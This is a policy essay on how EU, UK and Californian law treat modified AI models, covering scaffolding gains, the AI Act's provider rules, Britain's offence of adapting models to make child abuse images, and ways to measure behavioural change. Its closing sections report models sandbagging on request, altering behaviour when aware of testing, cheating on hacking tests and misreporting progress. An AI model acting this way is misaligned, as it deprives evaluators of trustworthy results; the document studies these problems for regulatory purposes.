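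Most enhancements in the survey, which included prompting methods and training a model to use tools, had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20. A gain of 5 is like adding four times the original training compute, which is twelve times the EU's one-third threshold. One agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test with no extra training, though it took about 80 times as much compute to run. Thresholds based on training compute don't count the compute used to run a model.

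Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and were not highly confident in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also limited to one kind of task.

More recent studies have compared scaffolds directly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models of similar ability with the same three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an agent repairs real software. The simplest scaffold could not retry a failed step or check its work. The second retried failed steps and kept only the relevant material in the model's context, and the third also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Every model scored higher with the second scaffold than the first, and higher still with the third. Going from the first to the third added 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within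 one scaffold changed the score by no more than 5.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect from scaffolding. It tested three open-weight models on 642 repair tasks with three scaffolds that programmers already use. Scaffolds explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a model solved a task, and the choice of model explained 2.7 percent. Scaffolds had a bigger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another.

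The table also includes figures from a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The survey's comparisons are rougher because the settings did not always match.

| Source | Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
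| | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |
| | Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 0.9 (before rounding) |

Stronger models seem to need less help from a scaffold, perhaps because they can plan and correct mistakes themselves. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly every task, so a better scaffold could not have helped them much. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 21 with one scaffold and 32 with another. The studies also had different starting points, since Zhang and colleagues built their simplest scaffold to be poor, while Dan and colleagues used three that were already good.

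Even the worst scaffold in each experiment let the model run commands, so the experiments measure only what a better scaffold adds. The first scaffold presumably adds far more, because a model that can only write text cannot edit a file or enter a network until some software carries out its instructions. Both experiments also tested only software repair, but tools can help in other fields too. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, access to a web browser accounted for part of the gain in biology.

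### Substantial modification and Article 25

Scaffolding cannot trigger the one-third rule, because that rule applies to models. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products built around models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Commission considers an agent to be an AI system because it contains a model and usually has an interface. The boundary between models and systems isn't always clear, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that this leaves companies unsure who has a provider's duties when a product combines many components.

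Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery. Others are systems intended for listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on accuracy, data and human oversight, among other things.

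The Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment.

This definition doesn't require a change to the weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June report from a European think tank, lists agent scaffolding, new tools, new data sources and revised instructions among the changes that could alter a high-risk system's risks. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that companies will adjust a system's instructions instead of fine-tuning it so they can argue that they haven't substantially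 modified it. That argument looks weak because the definition depends on the effect of a change, not the technique.

Article 25 determines who is responsible. The official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways for someone else to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- putting their own name or trademark on it
- making a substantial modification, after which it is still high-risk
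- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The third can apply with hardly any technical work. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a standard prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it added only a prompt and some connecting software.

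The provider of the original system then loses that role for the modified version, but it must supply documentation, describe known failures and give the new provider access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on the help they will give the provider. People who publish free, open-source tools, including scaffolds, are exempt from this requirement. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, and it is hard to see how a developer could make such an agreement with every company that downloads its weights.

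None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved their start date for the eight listed areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Systems in regulated products have until 2028.

Even then, the rules will not cover the kind of scaffolding that worries security officials most, because breaking into computer networks is not one of the listed uses. A company that built a scaffold to make an open-weight model much better at hacking would not have to go through a conformity assessment unless the system fell into a high-risk category for some other reason, even though a company using the same model to rank job applicants would.

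### Agents without a fixed purpose

Intended purpose is a workable test for a recruiting tool, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, which may do almost anything its user asks. CERRE describes human resources staff who use a company's general assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. It is unclear whether the company, which never set out to build a hiring system, has become the provider of one.

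Agents make this harder because they choose their own steps. An agent told to fill a vacancy quickly might start ranking applicants even though nobody deployed it for that. CERRE concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. A general-purpose system also has no initial conformity assessment to compare a modified version with.

The Commission's draft guidelines would fill part of this gap. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, they would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including the instructions and terms of service. This gives providers certainty, but it also makes a system's status depend on its paperwork. Providers of two identical agents could have different duties because only one had excluded high-risk uses in its documents. The approach would work better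 if providers could no longer rely on the exclusion once they knew that customers were ignoring it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that EU product law treats modification as happening at a particular time, whereas agents are modified continuously. The Act partly allows for this, since changes that a provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial. A provider can therefore avoid later work by describing its plans broadly. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one. A similar check on successive modifiers would improve the one-third rule for models.

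### Should scaffolding count?

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that scaffolding should count as a modification. A company that runs an open-weight model in a loop and connects it to a live database has, in the paper's words, "fundamentally altered the system's agency". This is convincing when the company turns a model that only answers questions into one that acts. California's vetoed SB 1047 went further and treated any copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative, though it made the original developer responsible.

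The objection is that almost every software company now connects models to other programs. CERRE warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose could turn many businesses that merely use AI into providers of high-risk systems. Mini-swe-agent, one of the scaffolds Dan and colleagues tested, has about 100 lines of code, and a competent programmer could write it in an afternoon. Programmers also change their scaffolds all the time, and for the strongest open models many of those changes may barely affect the result. If each change created a new regulated system, companies would have to assess many changes that made no difference to safety.

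The objection is much weaker against a rule that depends on what the scaffolding achieves. EU law already works this way for hiring and the other listed uses, and it places no high-risk duties on someone who writes an ordinary coding agent. A law could similarly name a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a defended network unaided, and place duties on anyone who markets a model and scaffold that together have that ability when the model with basic tools does not. A regulator could test this by running the same model with the scaffold and then with basic tools.

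Developers of general-purpose scaffolds should not normally have such duties, because the same code is harmless with a weak model and they cannot know which model people will use. But for a scaffold built and advertised for attacking networks, a test based on its purpose would work better.

Most of the responsibility for foreseeable scaffolding should stay with the original developer, who can test a model with good tools before releasing it. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which developers take precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level, to allow for later enhancements. The results for Inkling suggest that this buffer should be large. A developer that tested Inkling on the hardest tasks with the worst of the three scaffolds would have missed a third of what it could do with the best one.

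Zhang and colleagues want everyone who publishes an agent's test score to describe the scaffold in a standard form, so that readers can tell how much of the score is due to the model. Developers of open-weight models could describe the scaffolds used in their safety tests in the same way. That would supply the baseline that general-purpose systems now lack. A company that built a more powerful scaffold could then check whether it had gone beyond what the developer tested. The developer would have to repeat the tests as public scaffolds improved.

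## The British offence of adapting an AI model to make child abuse images

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), adapting an AI model to make sexual images of children will be a crime in Britain, however little computing power the change takes. The offence uses a purpose test, which depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do, so a court will not have to decide whether the result is a new model.

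The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on June 29, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a note for police forces by the law firm DWF. This offence was not among them, and in August the official online text still marked it as not in force.

### What prompted the offence

British law already prohibited making, possessing or sharing abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but it did not prohibit models adapted to produce them. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that offenders were training off-the-shelf models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. Some sold the results to other offenders at a large profit. Open weights make it easier to train models this way without being noticed.

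Much of the evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. It found a web page with links to models adapted to make images of 128 named victims. It assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, an increase of 26,385 percent, which implies that it had found 13 the year before. The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

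The web page is the most direct evidence that people adapt models for this purpose. The other figures count images and videos but don't show how many came from adapted models, and they depend partly on how hard the charity looks. They do show that the problem is growing quickly, even allowing for the very low starting point for videos.

### The wording of the offence

The Act makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for "facilitating" their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator".

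A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which is broad enough to cover a complete model, an adapter, scaffolding or a website that runs a model for its users. An adapter can count even without a base model, much as a conversion part can count as a machine gun under American law. The definition does not mention AI or any technique, so it covers merging models for this purpose as well as fine-tuning them.

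The offence has separate, almost identical versions for England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. Scotland's version covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, while the others also cover images such as drawings.

The Act does not state a mental element for making or adapting a generator. The words "for use for" imply a purpose, but the Act does not specify whether a court should look for the modifier's actual intention or infer the purpose from the thing itself. For possession and supply, the relevant purpose is that of whoever made or adapted the thing, and the person who has it now need not share that purpose. That person has a defence if they prove that they did not know it was a generator and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who received one without asking for it also has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

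The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Offenders sentenced to at least 12 months, or six in Northern Ireland, are also subject to the police notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who consented to it or connived at it are guilty too.

UK nationals and companies can commit the offence abroad. A foreigner who adapts a model in another country is mostly beyond the law's reach, but anyone in Britain who knowingly downloads a copy commits the possession offence. In principle, covering possession deals with copying better than a rule limited to sales would, but police still have to find the copies.

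The Act also extends an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover advice on making AI-generated abuse images. The IWF had found such guides in 2023. In the American gun-kit dispute, judges disagreed about whether instructions and tools could change the legal status of an unfinished part. Parliament avoided that problem by making the instructions themselves illegal. The extended offence was not in force in August either.

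### Investigators and internet services

People have a defence if they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have similar defences when carrying out their functions.

Companies that only carry internet traffic are exempt. A platform that stores users' files, such as Hugging Face, commits no offence if it did not know that a file was a generator when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes it or blocks access after finding out. Platforms therefore have no duty under this offence to search for generators, but they cannot ignore a credible report.

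A site that runs uploaded models for its customers has less protection, because the exemption covers storing information but not using it to generate images. The site could still try to prove that it had no cause to suspect what the model was for.

### Letting developers test their models

To test its safeguards, a developer has to try to make the model produce child abuse images, and it commits a crime if it succeeds. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from running such tests or would "face significant legal risk" if they did. As a result, they could not find out when safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

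The Act lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers can include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. An earlier version of the bill allowed testing only to investigate child abuse image generators. In November 2025 the government proposed a broader power that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department also wanted the defence.

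Authorised testers can investigate whether someone has made or adapted a model for creating prohibited material. They can also test whether a model "may be used to create" it, which allows a developer to examine an ordinary model before release. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament has to approve the regulations but not each authorisation.

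This power has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations, and it is not clear that they have.

The regulations will matter most to developers of open-weight models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by retraining it as a hostile modifier would, and a developer that ran the same test on an image model would commit the new offence. Ministers can authorise such tests because the new offence is on the list of crimes to which the testing defence can apply. But the factsheet mentions only possessing generators, so the regulations should state that testers may also adapt models. Even then, the defence would not require testing, so a developer that does not want to know the result could choose not to test.

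### What the purpose test gets right

Under the British offence, fine-tuning a model to make child abuse images is a crime even if the fine-tune is far too small to reach any compute threshold. The offence depends on the modifier's purpose, so a much larger fine-tune for medical illustration is lawful.

The offence does not cover the hospital that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards, because the hospital did not adapt the model to make abuse images. The hospital also has no forms to file or threshold to calculate. This is probably the simplest rule for ordinary modifiers in any of the AI laws considered so far.

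The original developer's general-purpose model also remains lawful. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no such exemption. Developers of general-purpose models do not commit the offence because they did not make their models for this use. A developer who did would be as guilty as someone who modified a model for it. The Act's wording is narrower than the description given by the minister in the Lords, who said the clause criminalised image generators "which are used by offenders". Taken literally, that would cover any model that offenders had misused.

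### Models with mixed uses

Purpose will be easy to prove when someone has trained a model on abuse images of a named victim and advertised it to other offenders. It will be harder to prove when someone removes an image model's safeguards and publishes the modified model for making adult pornography, knowing that some users will make abuse images with it. That person foresaw the abuse images but did not, in the ordinary sense of the words, adapt the model for making them.

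The Act does not require making abuse images to be the only purpose, so a prosecutor could argue that it need only be one of several. That reading would prevent an offender from escaping liability by adding a harmless feature, but it would not cover someone who modifies a model without caring what users do with it.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also contains an offence aimed at "nudification" tools that make fake intimate images of adults. That offence has a more explicit test for purpose.

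| | Child abuse image generators | Fake intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| How a court judges purpose | Not specified | What a reasonable person would think, given all the circumstances |
| Defence of having no cause to suspect | Yes, for possession and supply | No |
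| Defence of taking all reasonable steps to prevent misuse | No | Yes, for images made without consent |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not in August 2026 | Since June 29, 2026 |

When the government proposed banning nudification tools, the online safety charity SWGfL worried that the ban would apply only to tools "designed exclusively" for that use. Companies could then avoid the ban by claiming that nudification was not a primary feature. The final text does not contain the word "exclusively". A court can consider a tool's advertising, default settings and features, whatever the company claims the tool is for.

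The drawback is less certainty, because a company with a general image editor cannot be sure what a jury will think a reasonable person would conclude. Police have had the Home Office's guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), since October, but it is not binding law.

The defence of taking all reasonable steps also raises the question, as California's pistol law does, of whether a developer of an open-weight model must keep the weights private to qualify. This is less of a concern for developers under the British offence, because they need the defence only if the prosecution has first shown that a reasonable person would think they made or supplied the model for creating child abuse images.

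The reasonable-person test would also make the child abuse offence clearer. Without it, the first court to hear a case about a mixed-use model will have to decide what "for use for" means.

### Models that need no adapting

The new offence does not cover a general model that can produce abuse images unless someone made or adapted it for that purpose. Anyone who uses such a general model to make an abuse image commits one of the older offences, but the developer and the people who share the model do not commit the new one. The new offence will become less useful if general models improve so much that offenders no longer need to adapt them.

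Parliament evidently knew about this gap, because it allowed testing of what a model "may be used" to create but limited the offence to things that someone has made or adapted. The EU recently prohibited systems that lack reasonable safeguards against sexual images made without consent, and this prohibition can cover a general system whatever its developer's purpose. According to *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, the Act also lets ministers make online safety regulations that apply to AI chatbots, which may give Britain another way to cover such systems.

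### Could the approach extend to weapons or hacking?

The child abuse offence works largely because the images are illegal whoever makes them. Only investigators and authorised testers have a lawful reason to adapt a model to produce them, so a prosecutor who proves that purpose has proved most of the case.

Hacking is different because attackers and defenders want the same ability. A security company may fine-tune a model to break into networks because its customers have hired it to find their weaknesses. A law against adapting models "for hacking" would cover that company, so the forbidden purpose would have to be hacking without permission. Britain already has roughly this offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to make or adapt a program or other article intending it to be used to commit a computer crime, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that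 way. Prosecutors could probably use the Act against someone who sells an open-weight model adapted for criminals, but would find it much harder to use against someone who publishes a powerful hacking model for everyone and sincerely hopes that defenders will benefit most.

The purpose of making biological weapons is easier to condemn, but legitimate work can produce the danger. A laboratory might train a model on virus data to design vaccines, and someone else could use the same model to make a virus more harmful. A purpose test would not cover the laboratory, which is fair to its scientists but does not make the model less dangerous.

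The test would also miss most people who remove refusals from language models, because they can truthfully say they wanted a model that answers every question. Prosecution after the fact is a weak safeguard when a single misuse could kill thousands of people, especially if the person who modified the model is anonymous or abroad.

A purpose offence would still be useful against people who knowingly adapt or sell models for making weapons or committing computer crimes. It would need a testing defence from the start, to protect worst-case tests like OpenAI's. For models whose makers had no bad purpose, legislators would need a separate rule based on what the model can do.

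## The Joint Research Centre's proposal to measure changes in behaviour

Applying a rule based on what a modified model can do requires measuring how much the modification changed the model. In October 2025 the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, released six studies by outside experts on how to apply the AI Act to general-purpose models. One of them, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), proposes measuring how a model's behaviour has changed and using the result to help decide whether the model is new.

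Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately set no threshold. They think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so policymakers and lawyers have to choose one. This resembles the heap problem in the gun-kit case. Their study is advice and does not represent the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre says the experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, but the one-third rule in those guidelines measures compute, not behaviour.

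### The distance between capability profiles

The method that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer starts with a capability profile, a short list of scores for broad mental abilities. A companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), explains how to produce a profile covering four abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

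The questions come from ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions taken from existing tests and described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). A language model uses written criteria to rate how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. A tested model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. When testers score one ability at a given level, they leave out questions that demand a higher level of any other ability, so a model does not get a low reasoning score just because the text was hard to read.

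The tester then compares the original model's scores with the altered model's. There are two main ways to turn the differences into one number:

L1 distance = the sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs

L∞ distance = the largest single difference, ignoring its sign

The scores in this example are invented, but the original's average of 3.9 is the same as GPT-4o's in Burden and colleagues.

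| Ability | Original | After maths training | After general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| L1 distance from the original | | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| L∞ distance from the original | | 0.8 | 0.3 |

General retraining changed the model more than maths training did when measured by the L1 distance, but less when measured by the L∞ distance. Only the generally retrained model would count as new under a threshold of 1.1 on the L1 distance, and only the maths model would under a threshold of 0.5 on the L∞ distance.

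Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it includes every ability and because successive changes add up. If one company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.5 and another then raises its comprehension score by 0.5, the L1 distance from the original is 1.0, but the L∞ distance is still 0.5. L1 would therefore help the regulator catch chains of modifiers who each stay below the one-third threshold, as long as it always measured from the original model.

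Both distances count a fall in a score the same as an equal rise. If a company compressed a model to run on phones and each score fell by 0.3, the L1 distance would be 1.2, the same as for the general retraining in the table. A safety law could fix this by counting only increases.

Different models can also have similar profiles. Burden and colleagues give average scores of 3.63 and 3.73 for two Llama models with 90 billion and 405 billion parameters, so the L1 distance between them could be as small as 0.4. That is less than half the distance between the original model in the table and its maths version.

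A more serious problem for safety is that the profile leaves out knowledge. ADeLe has separate scales for five branches of knowledge, but Pacchiardi and colleagues use only the four abilities, which they say makes the method easier to apply and only slightly less sensitive. The loss of sensitivity may be slight for general behaviour, but someone who teaches virology to a model whose developer had filtered the subject out might barely change its four scores, even though this is the kind of modification that most deserves to count as creating a new system.

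### Agreement answer by answer

Another method in the study compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to find out whether AI models make the same mistakes.

Simply counting matching answers would be misleading, because good models often agree just by both being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on about 81 percent of questions. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement that would be expected by chance:

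CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the results. The figure in the formula is the average over all questions. If *p* and *q* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has *n* options, then:

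expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Suppose each question has four options, and the original model and its altered version both give the correct one an average probability of 0.8. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.90, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means both models always choose the same option with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. A regulator could treat the altered model as new if the score fell below a chosen level.

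CAPA can make an exact copy of a model look unrelated to the original when the model is unsure of its answers. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every question and splits the other 0.2 equally among the three wrong ones, its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy are both 0.653, so CAPA is 0. A regulator could avoid this by using the simpler version of CAPA, which counts only the option each model picks and gives an exact copy a score of 1. But Goel and colleagues found that this version is less useful for predicting how models affect each other.

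The two methods in the study can also give conflicting results. An altered model might answer many questions differently but get the same share right at each level of difficulty, so CAPA would fall while the profile stayed the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models are supposed to handle a wide range of tasks, and because CAPA depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. They accept that comparing answers is better for detecting a change in one subject. That is a strong reason to prefer it for a law concerned with pathogens or hacking, although a low CAPA score shows only that the answers differ, not that they are more dangerous.

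### Estimating the change from how it was made

Testing every modified model would be slow, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, which are facts about a modification that might predict its effect. These include its cost, the compute it used, the amount and variety of its data, and the number of weights it changed. The one-third rule is one such proxy.

To test whether a proxy works, the Joint Research Centre proposes that researchers apply each common method of modification to several models in varying amounts and measure how much each model's capability profile changes. If a proxy predicts the change well, the regulator can convert a threshold for the profile into a threshold for the proxy. The study's example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Researchers would reduce the weights to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measure how much ability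 each model lost. The study does not report any such experiments.

A proxy validated in this way would be better than an untested number, but it would miss whatever changes the profile misses. It would also work best for popular methods, so a modifier could try to avoid the rule by using an unusual one.

Identical training can also have different effects. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven chat models fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs and raised the rate at which the models complied with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. When the same training was repeated with different random seeds, which control chance elements such as the order of the examples, the results typically varied by 5 points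 and in one case by 26. No proxy based on data or compute could have distinguished these runs, because they used the same data and compute.

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out prompting and scaffolding because these do not alter the model itself, even if they improve its performance. They accept that such changes might alter the AI system, which the Act regulates separately. This reading of the Act is consistent, but it treats some nearly identical changes differently. For example, someone can suppress a model's refusals either by altering its internal signals while it runs or by making an equivalent edit to its weights. The researchers would not count the first as a modification, but presumably would count the second.

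The definition of a modification excludes scaffolding, but the test can still include it. Burden and colleagues recommend giving every model the same tools and describing them in advance. If the original and the altered model have the same good scaffold, the difference between their scores is due to the weights.

### Why removing refusals barely registers

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as refusing dangerous requests. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained to stop refusing kept its general abilities, so its capability profile would hardly have changed, even though it now answered dangerous questions.

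CAPA could miss the change even on questions about dangerous subjects. A refusal is not one of the lettered options in a multiple-choice question, and Pacchiardi and colleagues advise testers to ignore any probability that the model gives to other text. Suppose a model gives 98 percent to the start of a refusal, 1.6 percent to option B and 0.4 percent to the other options. Once the refusal is ignored, option B has 1.6 ÷ 2, or 80 percent, of the remaining probability. A stripped version that never refused and gave option B 80 percent would look the same. Ignoring refusals is sensible for comparing knowledge, but it removes the evidence of changed behaviour that a safety regulator would want.

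Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a system's capabilities may stay the same while its propensities, "and hence risk", change. They suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile but leave that for later work.

Some of the same researchers have since begun that work. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that more of a capability usually helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overly cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The researchers therefore score a propensity by finding the range in which a model succeeds.

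Refusal would suit this approach, because a model can refuse too many requests to be useful or too few to be safe. But the first four propensities measured this way were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 28, which includes altruism, need for power and narcissism but not refusal of dangerous requests.

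Even without a full theory of propensities, a regulator could send the original and modified models the same dangerous requests and count how many each one answers. *RAS* (2026) proposes another way to audit refusals in open-weight models. A measure of refusals would be more useful as a warning than as a test of whether the model was new. For example, it could alert a hospital that its fine-tuning had accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

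### What a law would need from the test

The most basic requirement is an agreed set of tasks that are hard enough to show a difference. Tasks can become too easy within months. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on its short hacking exercises, both solved nearly all of the longest ones, which would take a person up to 12 hours. AISI reported that the exercises could no longer show how capable those models were. Harder tasks would not solve everything, because test results often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* attributes this finding to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

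The result also depends on how much computing the tester lets the model use for each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a hacking task could be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success fell below 80 percent. For one recent model, the estimate was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million. A law with a two-hour threshold would cover that model only if it were tested with the higher limit. Most tests use small limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount.

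AISI suggests reporting a curve of how performance rises with the budget. This is better science, but setting a legal threshold requires choosing one point on the curve. The law could set the budget at what a capable person seeking to misuse the model could afford, and raise it as computing gets cheaper.

Gaming the tests is a particular problem here because a modifier could avoid new duties by making the altered model look like the original. The modifier could train it to give the original's answers to published test questions and behave differently elsewhere. Burden and colleagues want the test data to be public so that others can repeat the results, but they also want to restrict access to the tests so that nobody can prepare for them. A regulator could largely meet both aims by publishing sample tasks and keeping the real ones secret.

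Models can also underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to reach a chosen score on a knowledge test. The models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperforming. With open weights, the tester can at least run the model without the modifier's instructions.

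Some models change their behaviour during tests without being told to. In Anthropic's audit of its closed model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of the transcripts contained a link between the model's awareness of being tested and a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gave little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models, many of them with open weights, had almost no such awareness until recently but came close to the level of American models within a few months.

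Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. All five leading models that the UK's AISI checked for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Testers therefore need to read records of what a model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that software bugs can make a task impossible, and that models with similar scores may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

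One attempt at each of 78 hacking tasks, the number in one of AISI's comparisons, would use up to 195 million tokens under the lower token limit and 3.9 billion under the higher one. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost up to $390 or $7,800, not including repeated attempts, staff to check the records, and tests in other subjects. A company that retrains a frontier model can easily afford this, but a hobbyist who makes a small fine-tune probably cannot. A regulator could run the tests itself and charge large companies, or require tests only when a modifier trains a model in a dangerous subject.

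Finally, the modifier needs the result before it publishes the weights. It can calculate its compute before training begins, but it can test behaviour only once the altered model exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt that anyone will find one soon. A company might therefore spend millions on training and only then learn that it has made a new model. That is a drawback, but companies in other industries also build products before testing them, and this one would still have time to comply or cancel the release.

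### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated how far a law should settle such details in advance. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules from standards by when the details are decided. Lawmakers who set a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, decide what is allowed before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards.

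Rules take more effort to write because lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance. Standards are harder to use, since drivers have to guess what a court will decide and the court has to work out the answer in each case. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be worth the initial effort when people often do the same kind of thing, and that standards suit rare and varied conduct. He also stressed that a rule does not have to be simple.

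The Commission's test for modified models is whether the change is significant. This is a standard, and the one-third figure is a simple rule of thumb for applying it. A behaviour test with published types of task, a fixed token budget and a numerical threshold would be a complicated rule. It would also be expensive, because researchers would have to validate it and replace its tasks as models improved.

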